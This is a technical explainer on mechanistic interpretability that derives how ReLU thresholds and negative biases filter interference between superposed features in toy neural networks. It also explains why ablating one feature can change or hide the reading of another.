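# How neural networks filter interference between superposed features, and why the filter makes features hard to separate

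## Features, overlapping directions and interference

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from layer to layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internals produce its behaviour, try to work out which properties of the input those numbers represent. Much of their work is based on the superposition hypothesis, which is that a layer with $m$ numbers can hold the values of far more than $m$ properties, because each property has its own direction in the space of activations and the directions may overlap. When directions overlap, the presence of one property makes the activations look slightly as if others were present too. Researchers call this effect interference.

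Interference can link two features inside a network even when they are statistically independent in the data. Suppose that knowing whether a text is in French gives no information about whether it mentions a dog. Removing the French component from the activations can still change the value that a later layer computes for "dog". This happens partly because the features' directions overlap, and partly because networks suppress interference with thresholds, which act on the sum of everything that reaches them.

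Ablation means removing something from a network and measuring what changes. The simplest version sets a value to zero. A common variant, described in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), replaces the value with its average over a dataset. Interpretability researchers rely on ablation because evidence that is easier to get is correlational. For example, a neuron may fire at every mention of a dog even though nothing later in the network uses its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists predicting the effects of ablation as one test of an explanation. If removing a feature makes a behaviour disappear, the feature was necessary for that behaviour under the tested conditions, though *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that another feature might compensate on different data. This inference is clearest when the ablation removes only the feature being tested.

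### Features as directions

"Feature" has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considered three. The first, any function of the input, seemed too broad because it would include cat-plus-car, which looks like a mixture of two features. The second, any property that humans understand, seemed too narrow because a protein-folding network may detect a chemical structure that nobody has a word for yet. The paper leaned towards the third, slightly circular definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, instead defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. For the mathematics, it is enough to define a feature as a property of the input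 that the network represents, with a value that is zero when the property is absent.

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the values of $n$ features on some input. Each feature has a feature direction $w_i$, a vector of $m$ numbers, and the layer's activation vector $h$ is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's value:

$$h = Wx = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_n w_n .$$

The $n$ columns of the matrix $W$ are the feature directions. Whether a text is in French may be a very complicated function of its characters, but once the network has computed this value, it scales the French direction by it and adds the result to $h$. Only this last step is linear. The classic evidence for such directions comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Barez and colleagues consider linearity a useful approximation that holds in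 some settings, and they cite many counterexamples.

We also assume that there are more features than dimensions, $n > m$, and that the features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs. For example, a feature that represents Martin Luther King is zero on most words in most texts.

### Signal and interference in a readout

Suppose a later neuron needs the value of feature $i$. The obvious way to get it is to take a weighted sum of the activations, with the feature's own direction as the weights, and add a bias $b_i$. This is the readout of feature $i$, and substituting the formula for $h$ splits it up:

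$$w_i \cdot h + b_i = \|w_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j + b_i .$$

The term $\|w_i\|^2 x_i$ is the signal, and the sum over the other features is the interference. The coefficients are the entries of the $n \times n$ matrix $G = W^\top W$. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the feature directions, and its off-diagonal entries $G_{ij} = w_i \cdot w_j$ are the overlaps. If $G$ is the identity matrix and the biases are zero, each readout equals its own feature.

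For example, suppose three features have directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120° to each other, so that the overlap between any two is $-\tfrac12$, and there are no biases. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the three readouts are 1, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. If feature 2 is also active with value 1, the readouts become $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$. Feature 2 has halved the readout of feature 1, and deleting feature 2 restores it to 1.

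$G$ depends only on the weights, whereas independence depends on how often two features occur together in the data, so independent features can overlap as much as any others. The effect on the readout is at least predictable, because deleting feature $j$ shifts the readout of feature $i$ by exactly $-G_{ij}x_j$, whatever else is active.

### Why some overlap is unavoidable

A space of $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some pair must overlap, and there is a floor under how much. If all feature directions have length 1, then

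$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{n(n-m)}{m} .$$

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Every direction has length 1, so the diagonal entries of $G$ are all 1 and add up to $n$. The eigenvalues of $G$ also add up to $n$, and at most $m$ of them are nonzero because $W$ has only $m$ rows. If $m$ numbers add up to $n$, their squares add up to at least $n^2/m$, with the minimum when all are equal. The squared entries of $G$ have the same sum as its squared eigenvalues. The diagonal contributes $n$ to that sum, so the squared off-diagonal entries add up to at least $n^2/m - n$, which is the bound.

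For the three directions in a plane, the bound is 1.5. The arrangement meets it exactly, since each of the six off-diagonal entries squares to $\tfrac14$. A regular pentagon, with five features in two dimensions, also meets its bound of 7.5.

The bound sets the minimum total overlap but not how it is distributed across features. With $n = 2m$, a network can reach the minimum by arranging its features in antipodal pairs, two features in opposite directions along one dimension. Each feature then overlaps completely with its partner and not at all with the rest. The network can also spread the same total thinly across all pairs of features. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the bound works out to a typical overlap of only about 0.03 between any two. These small overlaps add up to a typical interference of about 0.13 when twenty other features are active at value 1 and the overlaps have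 effectively random sign.

Better readout weights can remove only part of the interference. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance. For directions that meet the bound, Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout reduces the total squared error from $n(n-m)/m$ to $n-m$, in units of one feature's variance. For the pentagon, the error falls from 7.5 to 3. No linear readout can bring the error below $n-m$, whatever the directions.

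### Mixed neurons are not enough

Researchers originally proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. But neurons can be polysemantic even when features don't interfere. If two features lie along the axes of a plane, each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, with weights of about 0.71 in absolute value. The directions are still perpendicular and $G$ is still the identity, so there is no interference and the readouts are still perfect.

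The definition of superposition therefore has to concern directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of features as being in superposition if every feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other, and a single decoder can recover every feature's value to within a chosen tolerance. The second condition is needed because a plane can contain any number of directions, but they represent features only if the features' values can be recovered. In the usual sense of "superposition", the features must also outnumber the dimensions.

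By this standard, the evidence for superposition in large language models is less direct than the idea's popularity suggests. Random initialisation can produce polysemantic neurons even in a network with enough dimensions to give each feature its own, and sparse autoencoders (models that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions) can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Barez and colleagues still classify superposition in language models as a hypothesis. The evidence is more direct in small networks whose features are known.

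### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a network small enough to inspect completely. It squeezes $n$ feature values into $m$ numbers and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b) .$$

The inner part, $W^\top W x + b$, is the list of readouts from above, one for each feature. The ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The baseline is the same model without the ReLU, $x' = W^\top W x + b$, so any difference between the two models comes from the ReLU.

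The data are synthetic, because nobody knows the true features of real data. Each $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the other features. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise a squared error in which each feature has an importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2 .$$

One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear model gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and dropped the other fifteen, using the bias to output their average values. Sparsity made no difference to this solution. The ReLU model did the same on dense data. As sparsity rose, it began to store extra features, at first as antipodal pairs among the less important ones, while the most important features kept their own dimensions. At high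 sparsity, all the features shared dimensions. A run with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave essentially the same result.

A model with two dimensions for five features keeps more of them as the data becomes sparser. On dense data it keeps two, at right angles to each other. At 80 percent sparsity it keeps four, as two antipodal pairs, and at 90 percent it keeps all five, as a pentagon.

The linear model's refusal to share follows from the overlap bound. For normally distributed inputs, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result on linear networks to show that the loss behaves like

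$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|w_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(w_j \cdot w_i)^2 ,$$

a penalty for features left out plus a penalty for interference. Set all importances to 1. Dropping the $n-m$ surplus features costs $n-m$. Keeping all $n$ at full length costs at least $n(n-m)/m$, which is larger by a factor of $n/m$. Shortening the directions can bring the cost of sharing down to $n-m$ but never below it, so a linear model has nothing to gain from superposition.

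The ReLU can turn interference on an absent feature into zero, which is the correct value. Shi and colleagues calculate the benefit in the smallest possible case, where two independent features point in opposite directions in one dimension. Each feature equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout explains a share of $1 - p/(1-p)$, or about 95 percent at $p = 0.05$. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) derives more generally that a code without superposition is never optimal for features that are independent, equally important and rarely active.

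Independence is a strong assumption here. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of ReLU network on records of which of 10,000 common words occurred in each passage of real text, and found that interference between correlated features can improve the reconstruction. "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, so a little leakage from one into the readout of the other makes the reconstruction more accurate. Networks with few dimensions, or with a training penalty on large weights, made the most use of this. Interference between independent features only adds error, which the network has to either remove or leave in its output. In the two-feature example, all of the remaining 5 percent comes from inputs on which both features are present.

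## How a ReLU and a bias remove interference

A ReLU filters best when exactly one feature is active, because every other readout should then be zero. Sparse data contains many such inputs. If a model has five features and each is active 5 percent of the time, about 77 percent of inputs contain no active features, 20 percent contain one, and 2 percent contain two or more.

### The loss with one active feature

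Elhage and colleagues sort the toy model's inputs by the number of active features. Each feature is active with probability $1-S$, so the loss becomes

$$L = S^n L_0 + S^{n-1}(1-S)\,L_1 + \dots + (1-S)^n L_n ,$$

where $L_k$ adds up the errors over all the ways in which exactly $k$ features can be active. As $S$ approaches 1, the terms with $L_0$ and $L_1$ dominate. On an empty input each readout is just its bias, so $L_0$ is zero as long as no bias is positive. That leaves $L_1$.

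Set all importances to 1 and suppose that only feature $i$ is active, with value $x$. The activation vector is $x w_i$. The readout of feature $i$ is $\|w_i\|^2 x + b_i$, which should equal $x$. The readout of any other feature $j$ is $(w_i \cdot w_j)x + b_j$, which should come out as zero. Squaring the errors after the ReLU and averaging over $x$ between 0 and 1 gives

$$L_1 = \sum_i \int_0^1 \bigl(x - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2 x + b_i)\bigr)^2 dx \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} \int_0^1 \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl((w_i \cdot w_j)\,x + b_j\bigr)^2 dx .$$

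Elhage and colleagues call the first sum feature benefit, because it shrinks as the network represents more features. A feature that the network leaves out adds $\tfrac13$, the average of $x^2$, to this sum, while a feature with a direction of length 1 and no bias adds nothing. The second sum, interference, measures the false readings on absent features.

In the linear model, an overlap of $-0.8$ adds as much to the loss as an overlap of $+0.8$, because the loss squares the errors they cause. With a ReLU, the negative overlap causes no error on an absent feature for any value of $x$, because the ReLU sets the negative readout to zero. If the bias is zero, the positive overlap still adds as much to the loss as before.

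The ReLU is useful here only because the loss penalises false readings. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein trained a model without a ReLU on 100 features in two dimensions, and scored only one target feature on each input. When they then activated each feature alone, its own output was the largest for 31 of the 100 features in the run they show. Their loss keeps the first sum in $L_1$ and drops the second, and the first sum is zero whenever all directions have length 1, however many there are. They describe the post as tentative. Researchers who replied objected that ignoring inactive features makes the task unrealistically easy, since neighbouring features would constantly give false readings. Roe and Goldstein accept that picking out one output acts as a hidden nonlinearity.

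$L_1$ is a better guide when overlapping features are rarely active together. With 80 features that are each present 5 percent of the time, the average input has four active features, and only 7 percent of inputs have exactly one. The trained toy models often reduce interference by arranging features into small groups, so that each feature overlaps only with others in its group. If the 80 features form antipodal pairs, an active feature's partner is also active only 5 percent of the time, and the other 78 features don't affect its readout.

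### Negative overlaps are free, but space for them is limited

If all directions have length 1 and all biases are zero, the first sum in $L_1$ vanishes and the second becomes one third of the sum of $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$. Elhage and colleagues compare minimising this sum to the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere when they repel one another. Here, however, two directions repel each other only if the angle between them is acute.

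A code with no acute angles therefore has zero loss on single-feature inputs. But a space of $m$ dimensions has room for at most $2m$ such directions. To see why, pick one direction $v$ and project all the others onto the space perpendicular to it. The overlap between two projected directions is

$$u \cdot w - (u \cdot v)(w \cdot v) .$$

The first term is zero or negative by assumption. Both factors in the second term are too, so their product can't be negative, and subtracting it can't make the overlap positive. Only the exact opposite of $v$ can disappear in the projection, so each step uses up one dimension and at most two directions. After $m$ steps, no dimensions or directions are left.

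Antipodal pairs reach the limit of $2m$ features. A plane can hold four features as two antipodal pairs, as it does in the toy model at 80 percent sparsity. In any arrangement of five features in a plane, at least one pair has a positive overlap.

### What a negative bias adds

A negative bias can also make positive overlaps harmless. If features $i$ and $j$ have an overlap of $g > 0$, then feature $i$ at value $x$ adds $gx$ to the readout of feature $j$. A bias of $-g$ or lower keeps that readout at or below zero for every $x$ up to 1, so the ReLU outputs zero.

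The same bias also reduces interference from many small contributions that add up. In the earlier example with 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, twenty active features at value 1 produced a typical interference of about 0.13. If this interference is roughly normally distributed, a ReLU without a bias leaves an average false reading of about 0.05 on each absent feature. A bias of $-0.26$ cuts the average to about 0.001.

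The bias reduces signal as well as interference, so it also takes 0.26 off the readout of a feature that is present. The network can compensate with longer feature directions, but these have larger overlaps, which need a stronger bias. Training therefore has to balance the lengths against the biases. Two of the three codes below need no bias, and the pentagon shows the drawback of using one.

### Two features in one dimension

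The antipodal pair has $W = [1, -1]$, so the single activation is $h = x_1 - x_2$. The readouts are $h$ for feature 1 and $-h$ for feature 2. For the two independent features from before, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, there are four possible inputs:

| Features present | Probability | $h$ | Outputs after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $(1-p)^2$ | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Only feature 1 | $p(1-p)$ | 1 | 1 and 0 |
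| Only feature 2 | $p(1-p)$ | −1 | 0 and 1 |
| Both | $p^2$ | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The outputs are wrong only in the last row, where the two features cancel and both seem absent. Deleting either feature would make the other reappear, as the next section explains. Each output is off by 1 with probability $p^2$, so its mean squared error is $p^2$. Each feature has variance $p(1-p)$, so the readout explains a share $R^2 = 1 - p^2/(p(1-p)) = 1 - p/(1-p)$ of the variance, which matches the earlier result.

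The linear readout's share of one half comes from a similar calculation. The best linear estimate of $x_1$ explains a share of its variance equal to the squared correlation between $x_1$ and $h$. Their covariance is $p(1-p)$, and the variance of $h$ is twice that because both features contribute equally to it, so the squared correlation is $\tfrac12$ for every $p$. The best linear estimate is $p + h/2$. For rare features, this is about $\tfrac12$ when only feature 1 is present and about $-\tfrac12$ when only feature 2 is.

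The ReLU readout works better when features are rarer. It explains 75 percent of the variance at $p = 0.2$ but only 50 percent at $p = \tfrac13$, where it is no better than the linear readout. Giving feature 1 the whole dimension and always outputting the average for feature 2 has a total error of $p(1-p)$, compared with $2p^2$ for the ReLU readout of both features, so these two options also break even at $p = \tfrac13$. Shi and colleagues use a weaker alternative that outputs zero for the dropped feature, which moves the break-even point to $p = \tfrac12$.

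Above the break-even point, other codes have lower loss. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying how sparse the features were and how important the second one was. They found sharp boundaries between dropping the second feature, pairing it with the first, and giving it the whole dimension. In their formulas, the losses of the three codes cross at these boundaries, so the best code changes abruptly. Shi and colleagues also report a calculation by Tom McGrath for the version without biases, which has a fourth outcome when both features are common and important. The two features' vectors then point the same way with a length of about 0.71, so each output is half the sum of the two features.

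Cancellation is less severe when features can take any value between 0 and 1, as they do in the toy model. If $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, the activation is 0.5, so the model outputs 0.5 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. Both outputs are too low by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. Averaging over uniformly distributed values gives $R^2 = 1 - 2p/(4-3p)$, or 97 percent at $p = 0.05$.

### Three features in a plane

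In the earlier example of three directions at 120°, a single active feature produced negative readings on the other two. The ReLU sets both to zero, so the reconstruction is exact at every value of the active feature and needs no bias term.

When features 1 and 2 are active, the readout of feature 1 is $x_1 - x_2/2$. If both are at 1, the outputs are $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, whereas an antipodal pair would output zero for both. The third feature, which is inactive, stays at zero. If the values are unequal, the weaker feature's output is zero when its value is at most half the stronger one's. The triangle therefore handles co-activation better than the pair, but it stores only 1.5 features per dimension instead of 2.

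The three directions add up to zero, so three equally active features, $x_1 = x_2 = x_3 = t$, produce the same activation vector as an empty input for any $t$. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can therefore tell the two inputs apart. More generally, adding the same amount to all three features leaves the vector unchanged, so $(0.9, 0.4, 0.4)$ produces the same vector as $(0.5, 0, 0)$.

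The ReLU resolves this ambiguity in favour of the input with fewer active features. If three independent features are each present on 5 percent of inputs, all three are present on only one input in 8,000, so this is nearly always the right choice. But the filter relies on the data staying sparse.

### Five features in a plane

In a regular pentagon, each feature direction is at 72° to its two neighbours and at 144° to the other two. If the directions have length 1, the overlap is 0.309 with each neighbour and $-0.809$ with each of the others. When only one feature is active, with value 1, and there is no bias, the ReLU sets the two readings of $-0.809$ to zero but leaves a false reading of 0.309 on each neighbour.

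A bias can remove these false readings too. Let $\ell^2$ be the squared length that all five directions share, and $b$ their common bias. For a feature at value 1 to have an output of 1, and its neighbours an output of zero, the two must satisfy

$$\ell^2 + b = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.309\,\ell^2 + b = 0 .$$

The solution is $\ell^2 = 1.447$ and $b = -0.447$. With these numbers, a single active feature at any value up to 1 causes no false readings.

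The price is a distorted readout of the active feature. At value $x$, its output is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1.447x - 0.447) = 1.447\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.309) .$$

Values below 0.309 become 0, 0.5 becomes 0.276, and 0.75 becomes 0.638. Only 0 and 1 are unchanged. If a feature's values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when it is present, the network outputs 0 for it on 31 percent of the inputs that contain it.

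This calibration keeps the arithmetic simple, but training finds a different one. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) derived an exact formula for the loss when one feature is active with a uniformly distributed value, and located its critical points, where the gradient is zero. Their pentagon has a squared length of 1.370 and a bias of $-0.282$, and several of their training runs settled on it. The table compares three versions of the pentagon, with the mean squared error summed over all five outputs for one active feature.

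| | Length 1, no bias | Exact at value 1 | Trained pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length | 1 | 1.447 | 1.370 |
| Bias | 0 | −0.447 | −0.282 |
| Output for a feature at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.088 |
| Output for a feature at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.276 | 0.403 |
| Values that vanish | none | below 0.309 | below 0.206 |
| False reading on each neighbour of a feature at 1 | 0.309 | 0 | 0.141 |
| Mean squared error | 0.064 | 0.032 | 0.016 |

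The trained pentagon lets some interference through. A neighbour gets a false reading only when the active feature is above 0.667, and it never exceeds 0.141. Allowing this interference lets the network use a weaker bias, which distorts the signal less. The output also overshoots slightly when the feature is 1, which reduces the shortfall in the middle of the range. The error is half that of the exact calibration and a quarter of that without a bias.

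Adding features to the plane distorts all of them more. For a square, Chen and colleagues find a length of 1 and a bias of zero, so the ReLU doesn't erase any feature values. For a hexagon, the squared length is 1.744 and the bias is $-0.618$, so the ReLU sets every feature value below 0.354 to zero. The network may still benefit from storing more features. In the model with six features, the average error on single-feature inputs is 0.111 if the network stores four as a square and drops two, 0.069 if it stores five as a pentagon, and 0.048 if it stores all six.

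The gain from an extra feature also depends on how often that feature occurs. Elhage and colleagues started from a pentagon of equally frequent features and made one of them rarer. At first the pentagon deformed smoothly as the other four features moved closer to the rare one. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution switched to two antipodal pairs, and the network stopped storing the rare feature.

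### What limits the number of features

The pentagon calculation works for any code whose directions all have the same length. Let $c$ be the largest cosine between any two directions, and suppose it is positive. A squared length of $1/(1-c)$ and a bias of $-c/(1-c)$ remove all interference from a single active feature, whose output becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c)/(1-c)$. For uniformly distributed values, the mean squared error is $c^2/3$. With $c = 0.1$, that is 1 percent of the error from leaving the feature out.

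For any fixed $c$, this error doesn't depend on the number of features, and the number of directions that fit into $m$ dimensions with pairwise cosines below $c$ grows exponentially with $m$. If only one feature were active at a time, a wide layer could therefore hold a very large number of features. In practice, the limit comes from inputs on which several features are active at once and their contributions add up to more than the threshold.

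An adversary can create such inputs deliberately. Elhage and colleagues changed the toy model's inputs by up to 10 percent of their average size, with each change chosen so that small contributions from many features would add up in a single readout. The networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these attacks as superposition formed. The usual way to find an attack is to follow the gradient of the loss, but this worked badly on very sparse models because their ReLUs were at zero, and so had no gradient, 99 percent of the time. The researchers worked out the best attacks from the weights instead.

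In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) prove how much a nonlinearity can help when data is very sparse. They replace the ReLU in the toy model with an odd power, $t^r$, and leave out the bias. They assume that there are more than $m^r$ features, which are independent, equally important and present with probability $p$, and that feature values are symmetric around zero. A power is a softer filter than a threshold because it shrinks small interference relative to the signal without ever reducing it to zero. For example, cubing turns an overlap of 0.3 into 0.027 and leaves 1 unchanged.

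Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner measure how much the best weights reduce the total squared error, compared with a network that always outputs zero. Without superposition, the reduction is of order $pm$, as if the network handled $m$ features well and ignored the others. A linear network can't do better even if its directions overlap. With superposition and $p \leq m^{-r}$, the reduction is of order $pm^r$. For ten dimensions and a cubic nonlinearity, the reduction grows like $1000p$ instead of $10p$ when $p$ is at most 0.001. Both expressions leave out constant factors, so the actual advantage could be much less than a hundredfold.

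The upper bound holds because the $r$-th power of a dot product between two vectors of length $m$ is itself a dot product between two longer vectors, whose $m^r$ entries are all the products of $r$ entries from the original vectors. The network's output is therefore a linear readout from $m^r$ numbers, which can substitute for at most about $m^r$ dimensions. To show that a network can come close to this limit, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner construct $m^r$ directions whose overlaps are all at most of order $1/\sqrt{m}$. Raising an overlap to the $r$-th power and squaring the result gives an error of at most order $m^{-r}$, so $m^r$ such errors sum to at most a constant.

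The condition $p \leq m^{-r}$ means that, on average, at most one of $m^r$ features is active, so the result describes much the same situation as $L_1$. For more frequent features, the gap between the upper and lower bounds widens. If the values also follow a strongly log-concave distribution, a class that includes the normal distribution, the reduction can't exceed order $m$ at any sparsity. The proof of this cap doesn't depend on the nonlinearity, but it assumes a symmetry that the toy model's values lack because they are never negative. Numerical optimisation with 6,000 features in 10 and 15 dimensions agreed with the theory for very sparse features and was inconclusive for denser ones. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that ordinary training would find directions as structured as those in their proof.

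### Correlated features

All of these codes depend on how often features occur together. In the antipodal pair, let $q$ be the probability that both features are present. Independence makes it $p^2$, but in general the ReLU readout has

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{q}{p(1-p)} .$$

The readout is perfect if the two features never occur together, but if they always do, the network outputs zero on every input.

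The trained toy models follow this pattern. When Elhage and colleagues made two features mutually exclusive, the network put them in opposite directions. Features that appeared together got perpendicular directions, or were placed side by side if there wasn't enough room. With two sets of ten co-occurring features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, so almost all the interference was between sets. At higher densities, a network that was short of space stored only the sum of a co-occurring pair.

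The features in those sets were active at the same time, but their exact values were independent. One feature's value was therefore a poor predictor of another's, and most interference between them was still noise. But in the word data of Prieto and colleagues, words predict one another closely enough for interference to help. The simplest case of helpful interference is two features that are always equal, stored in one dimension with both weights at $1/\sqrt2$. The readout of feature 1 is $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$, which equals $x_1$ on every input, so interference supplies half of the correct answer and doesn't need to be filtered out.

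The same thing can happen with many features. If a linear readout without a bias reconstructs feature $i$ perfectly, the signal $\|w_i\|^2 x_i$ and the interference must add up to $x_i$, so the interference is exactly

$$(1 - \|w_i\|^2)\,x_i .$$

This is possible for all features at once if the data vary along no more than $m$ independent directions. Real text only approximately meets this condition. The remaining variation causes errors, including false readings on absent features, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove some of these errors.

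Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of superposition. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear readout can recover its value to within the chosen tolerance, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can. Two independent features at $p = 0.05$ in an antipodal pair are in non-linear superposition for any tolerance between about 5 and 50 percent of the variance. The two identical features in the last example are in linear superposition.

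Weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, favours linear codes over filtering codes. A filtering code needs directions of length about 1 to preserve the signal, so for $n$ features the squared lengths add up to about $n$. For a linear code that projects the data onto its $m$ main directions of variation, the total is only $m$. With the two identical features, the total is 1 for the linear code and 2 for the filtering code. The difference is largest when $m$ is much smaller than $n$, which is also when there is the most interference to filter.

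To see when a network switches from one kind to the other, Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on 12 synthetic features arranged in a cycle, with neighbours correlated. A linear network placed the features on a circle, in the order of the cycle. The ReLU network did the same with fewer than six dimensions, but with six to ten it arranged the features in antipodal pairs instead. By the $2m$ limit, 12 features need at least six dimensions to avoid all positive overlaps. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension.

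A similar circle appeared in one of their word networks, which had 1,000 dimensions and was trained on Wikipedia text. January occurs near February and December more often than near August, and the main directions of variation in the raw month data already form a circle. The network's feature directions for the 12 months also formed a circle. No two of these directions were perpendicular, but a linear readout recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, so they were in linear superposition. The direction for "Christmas" pointed towards the months it tends to occur with. When all 12 months were present, their contributions to the readout of "Christmas" nearly cancelled, which prevented a false reading. In wider networks, the month directions became close to perpendicular, while the directions for Roman numerals kept an ordered arrangement.

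Researchers have found circles of months in real language models too, but a circle alone doesn't show that interference is helping. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. Each pair of numbers occurred only once, so the inputs had no correlations, yet the network still arranged the numbers in a circle. It was representing the sine and cosine of an angle, which it used to calculate the sum.

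In the text networks with 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed distinct clusters, as one would expect if they supported one another's readouts. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay.

Helpful interference and filtering can act on the same feature. The network barely reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. On real passages, the $R^2$ was above 0.5, because related words such as the band members' surnames added to the readout for "Beatles". These additions improved the reconstruction on 81 percent of the test passages that contained the word. When the related words occurred without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading. The one-feature loss is a poor guide to how well the network reconstructs such a word in real passages, because the network has learned to read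 it from its context.

Most words still depended on the filter. In a network with 800 dimensions, using an $R^2$ threshold of 0.5, Prieto and colleagues counted 4,073 words in non-linear superposition and 522, the most frequent ones, in linear superposition. The count of 522 may overstate how common helpful interference is, because the definition of linear superposition requires only some overlap with another feature, so a frequent word that has a dimension almost to itself would also qualify.

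## Why ablating one feature changes the reading of another

Deleting feature $j$ lowers the readout of feature $i$ by $a = G_{ij}x_j$, whatever else is active. The output after a ReLU may change by a different amount, because the ReLU sets negative readouts to zero. The readout is the sum of contributions from all active features, so the change in output depends on the other features too.

### What one ablation can do to an output

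Let $u$ be the readout of feature $i$ on some input, including the bias. Coefficient ablation of feature $j$ sets $x_j$ to zero and leaves all other feature values as they were. The readout of feature $i$ becomes $u - a$, and its output falls by

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(u - a) .$$

If this number is negative, the output rises. There are four cases, depending on whether the readout is above zero before and after the ablation:

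| Readout before | Readout after | Output falls by | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or below | Zero or below | 0 | No change, because the ReLU filters the contribution |
| Above zero | Above zero | $a$ | A linear leak: the whole contribution reaches the output |
| Above zero | Zero or below | $u$ | A reading disappears, often a false one |
| Zero or below | Above zero | $a - u$, a negative number | A hidden feature appears |

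Ablating a feature can make another feature's reading disappear only if $a$ is positive, and can make a hidden feature appear only if $a$ is negative. The drop in the output is never larger than $a$ in size and never has the opposite sign, so the ReLU can block or shrink the effect of an ablation but can't amplify it. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), changing one feature inevitably disturbs others that compete for the same directions. This is true of the readouts, but an output doesn't change if its readout stays below zero.

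The filter protects absent features much better than present ones. The readout of an absent feature can be well below zero, where small changes don't affect the output. A present feature registers only if its readout is above zero, where contributions from other features pass through in full. In the pentagon with squared length 1.447 and bias $-0.447$, when two neighbouring features both have value 1, each has an output of 1.447. Deleting one lowers the other's output to 1.

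### Two features that hide each other

Take the antipodal pair with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.6$, so that the activation is $h = 0.4$. The outputs before and after each ablation are:

| Ablated | $h$ | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting feature 1 raises output 2 from zero to 0.6, the true value of feature 2. Deleting feature 2 raises output 1 from 0.4 to 1 and leaves output 2 at zero. An ablation test on this input would therefore show that feature 2 has no effect on its own output but a large effect on output 1, even though the two features are independent.

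The effects of deleting each feature alone also don't sum to the effect of deleting both. The interaction term is the change from deleting both features minus the sum of the changes from deleting each one alone. For output 1, the separate changes are $-0.4$ and $+0.6$, which sum to $+0.2$. Deleting both features changes the output by $-0.4$, so the interaction term is $-0.4 - 0.2 = -0.6$, the same as for output 2. In general, the interaction term of an antipodal pair is $-\min(x_1, x_2)$ on both outputs, which is also the amount by which co-activation distorts each reading.

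For any two features and any output, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be their contributions to the readout, and let $c$ be the bias plus the contributions of all other features. The interaction term is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c + a_1 + a_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c + a_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c + a_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(c) .$$

Without the ReLU, the interaction term would always be zero. With it, the term is zero if all four readouts are on the same side of the threshold, or if either feature is absent. Otherwise, its sign depends on the signs of the two contributions, because the slope of a ReLU never decreases. The term is never positive when the contributions have opposite signs, since one can mask the effect of the other. If they have the same sign, they can cross the threshold together when neither could alone, so the term is never negative. The 'size' of the term can't exceed that of the smaller contribution.

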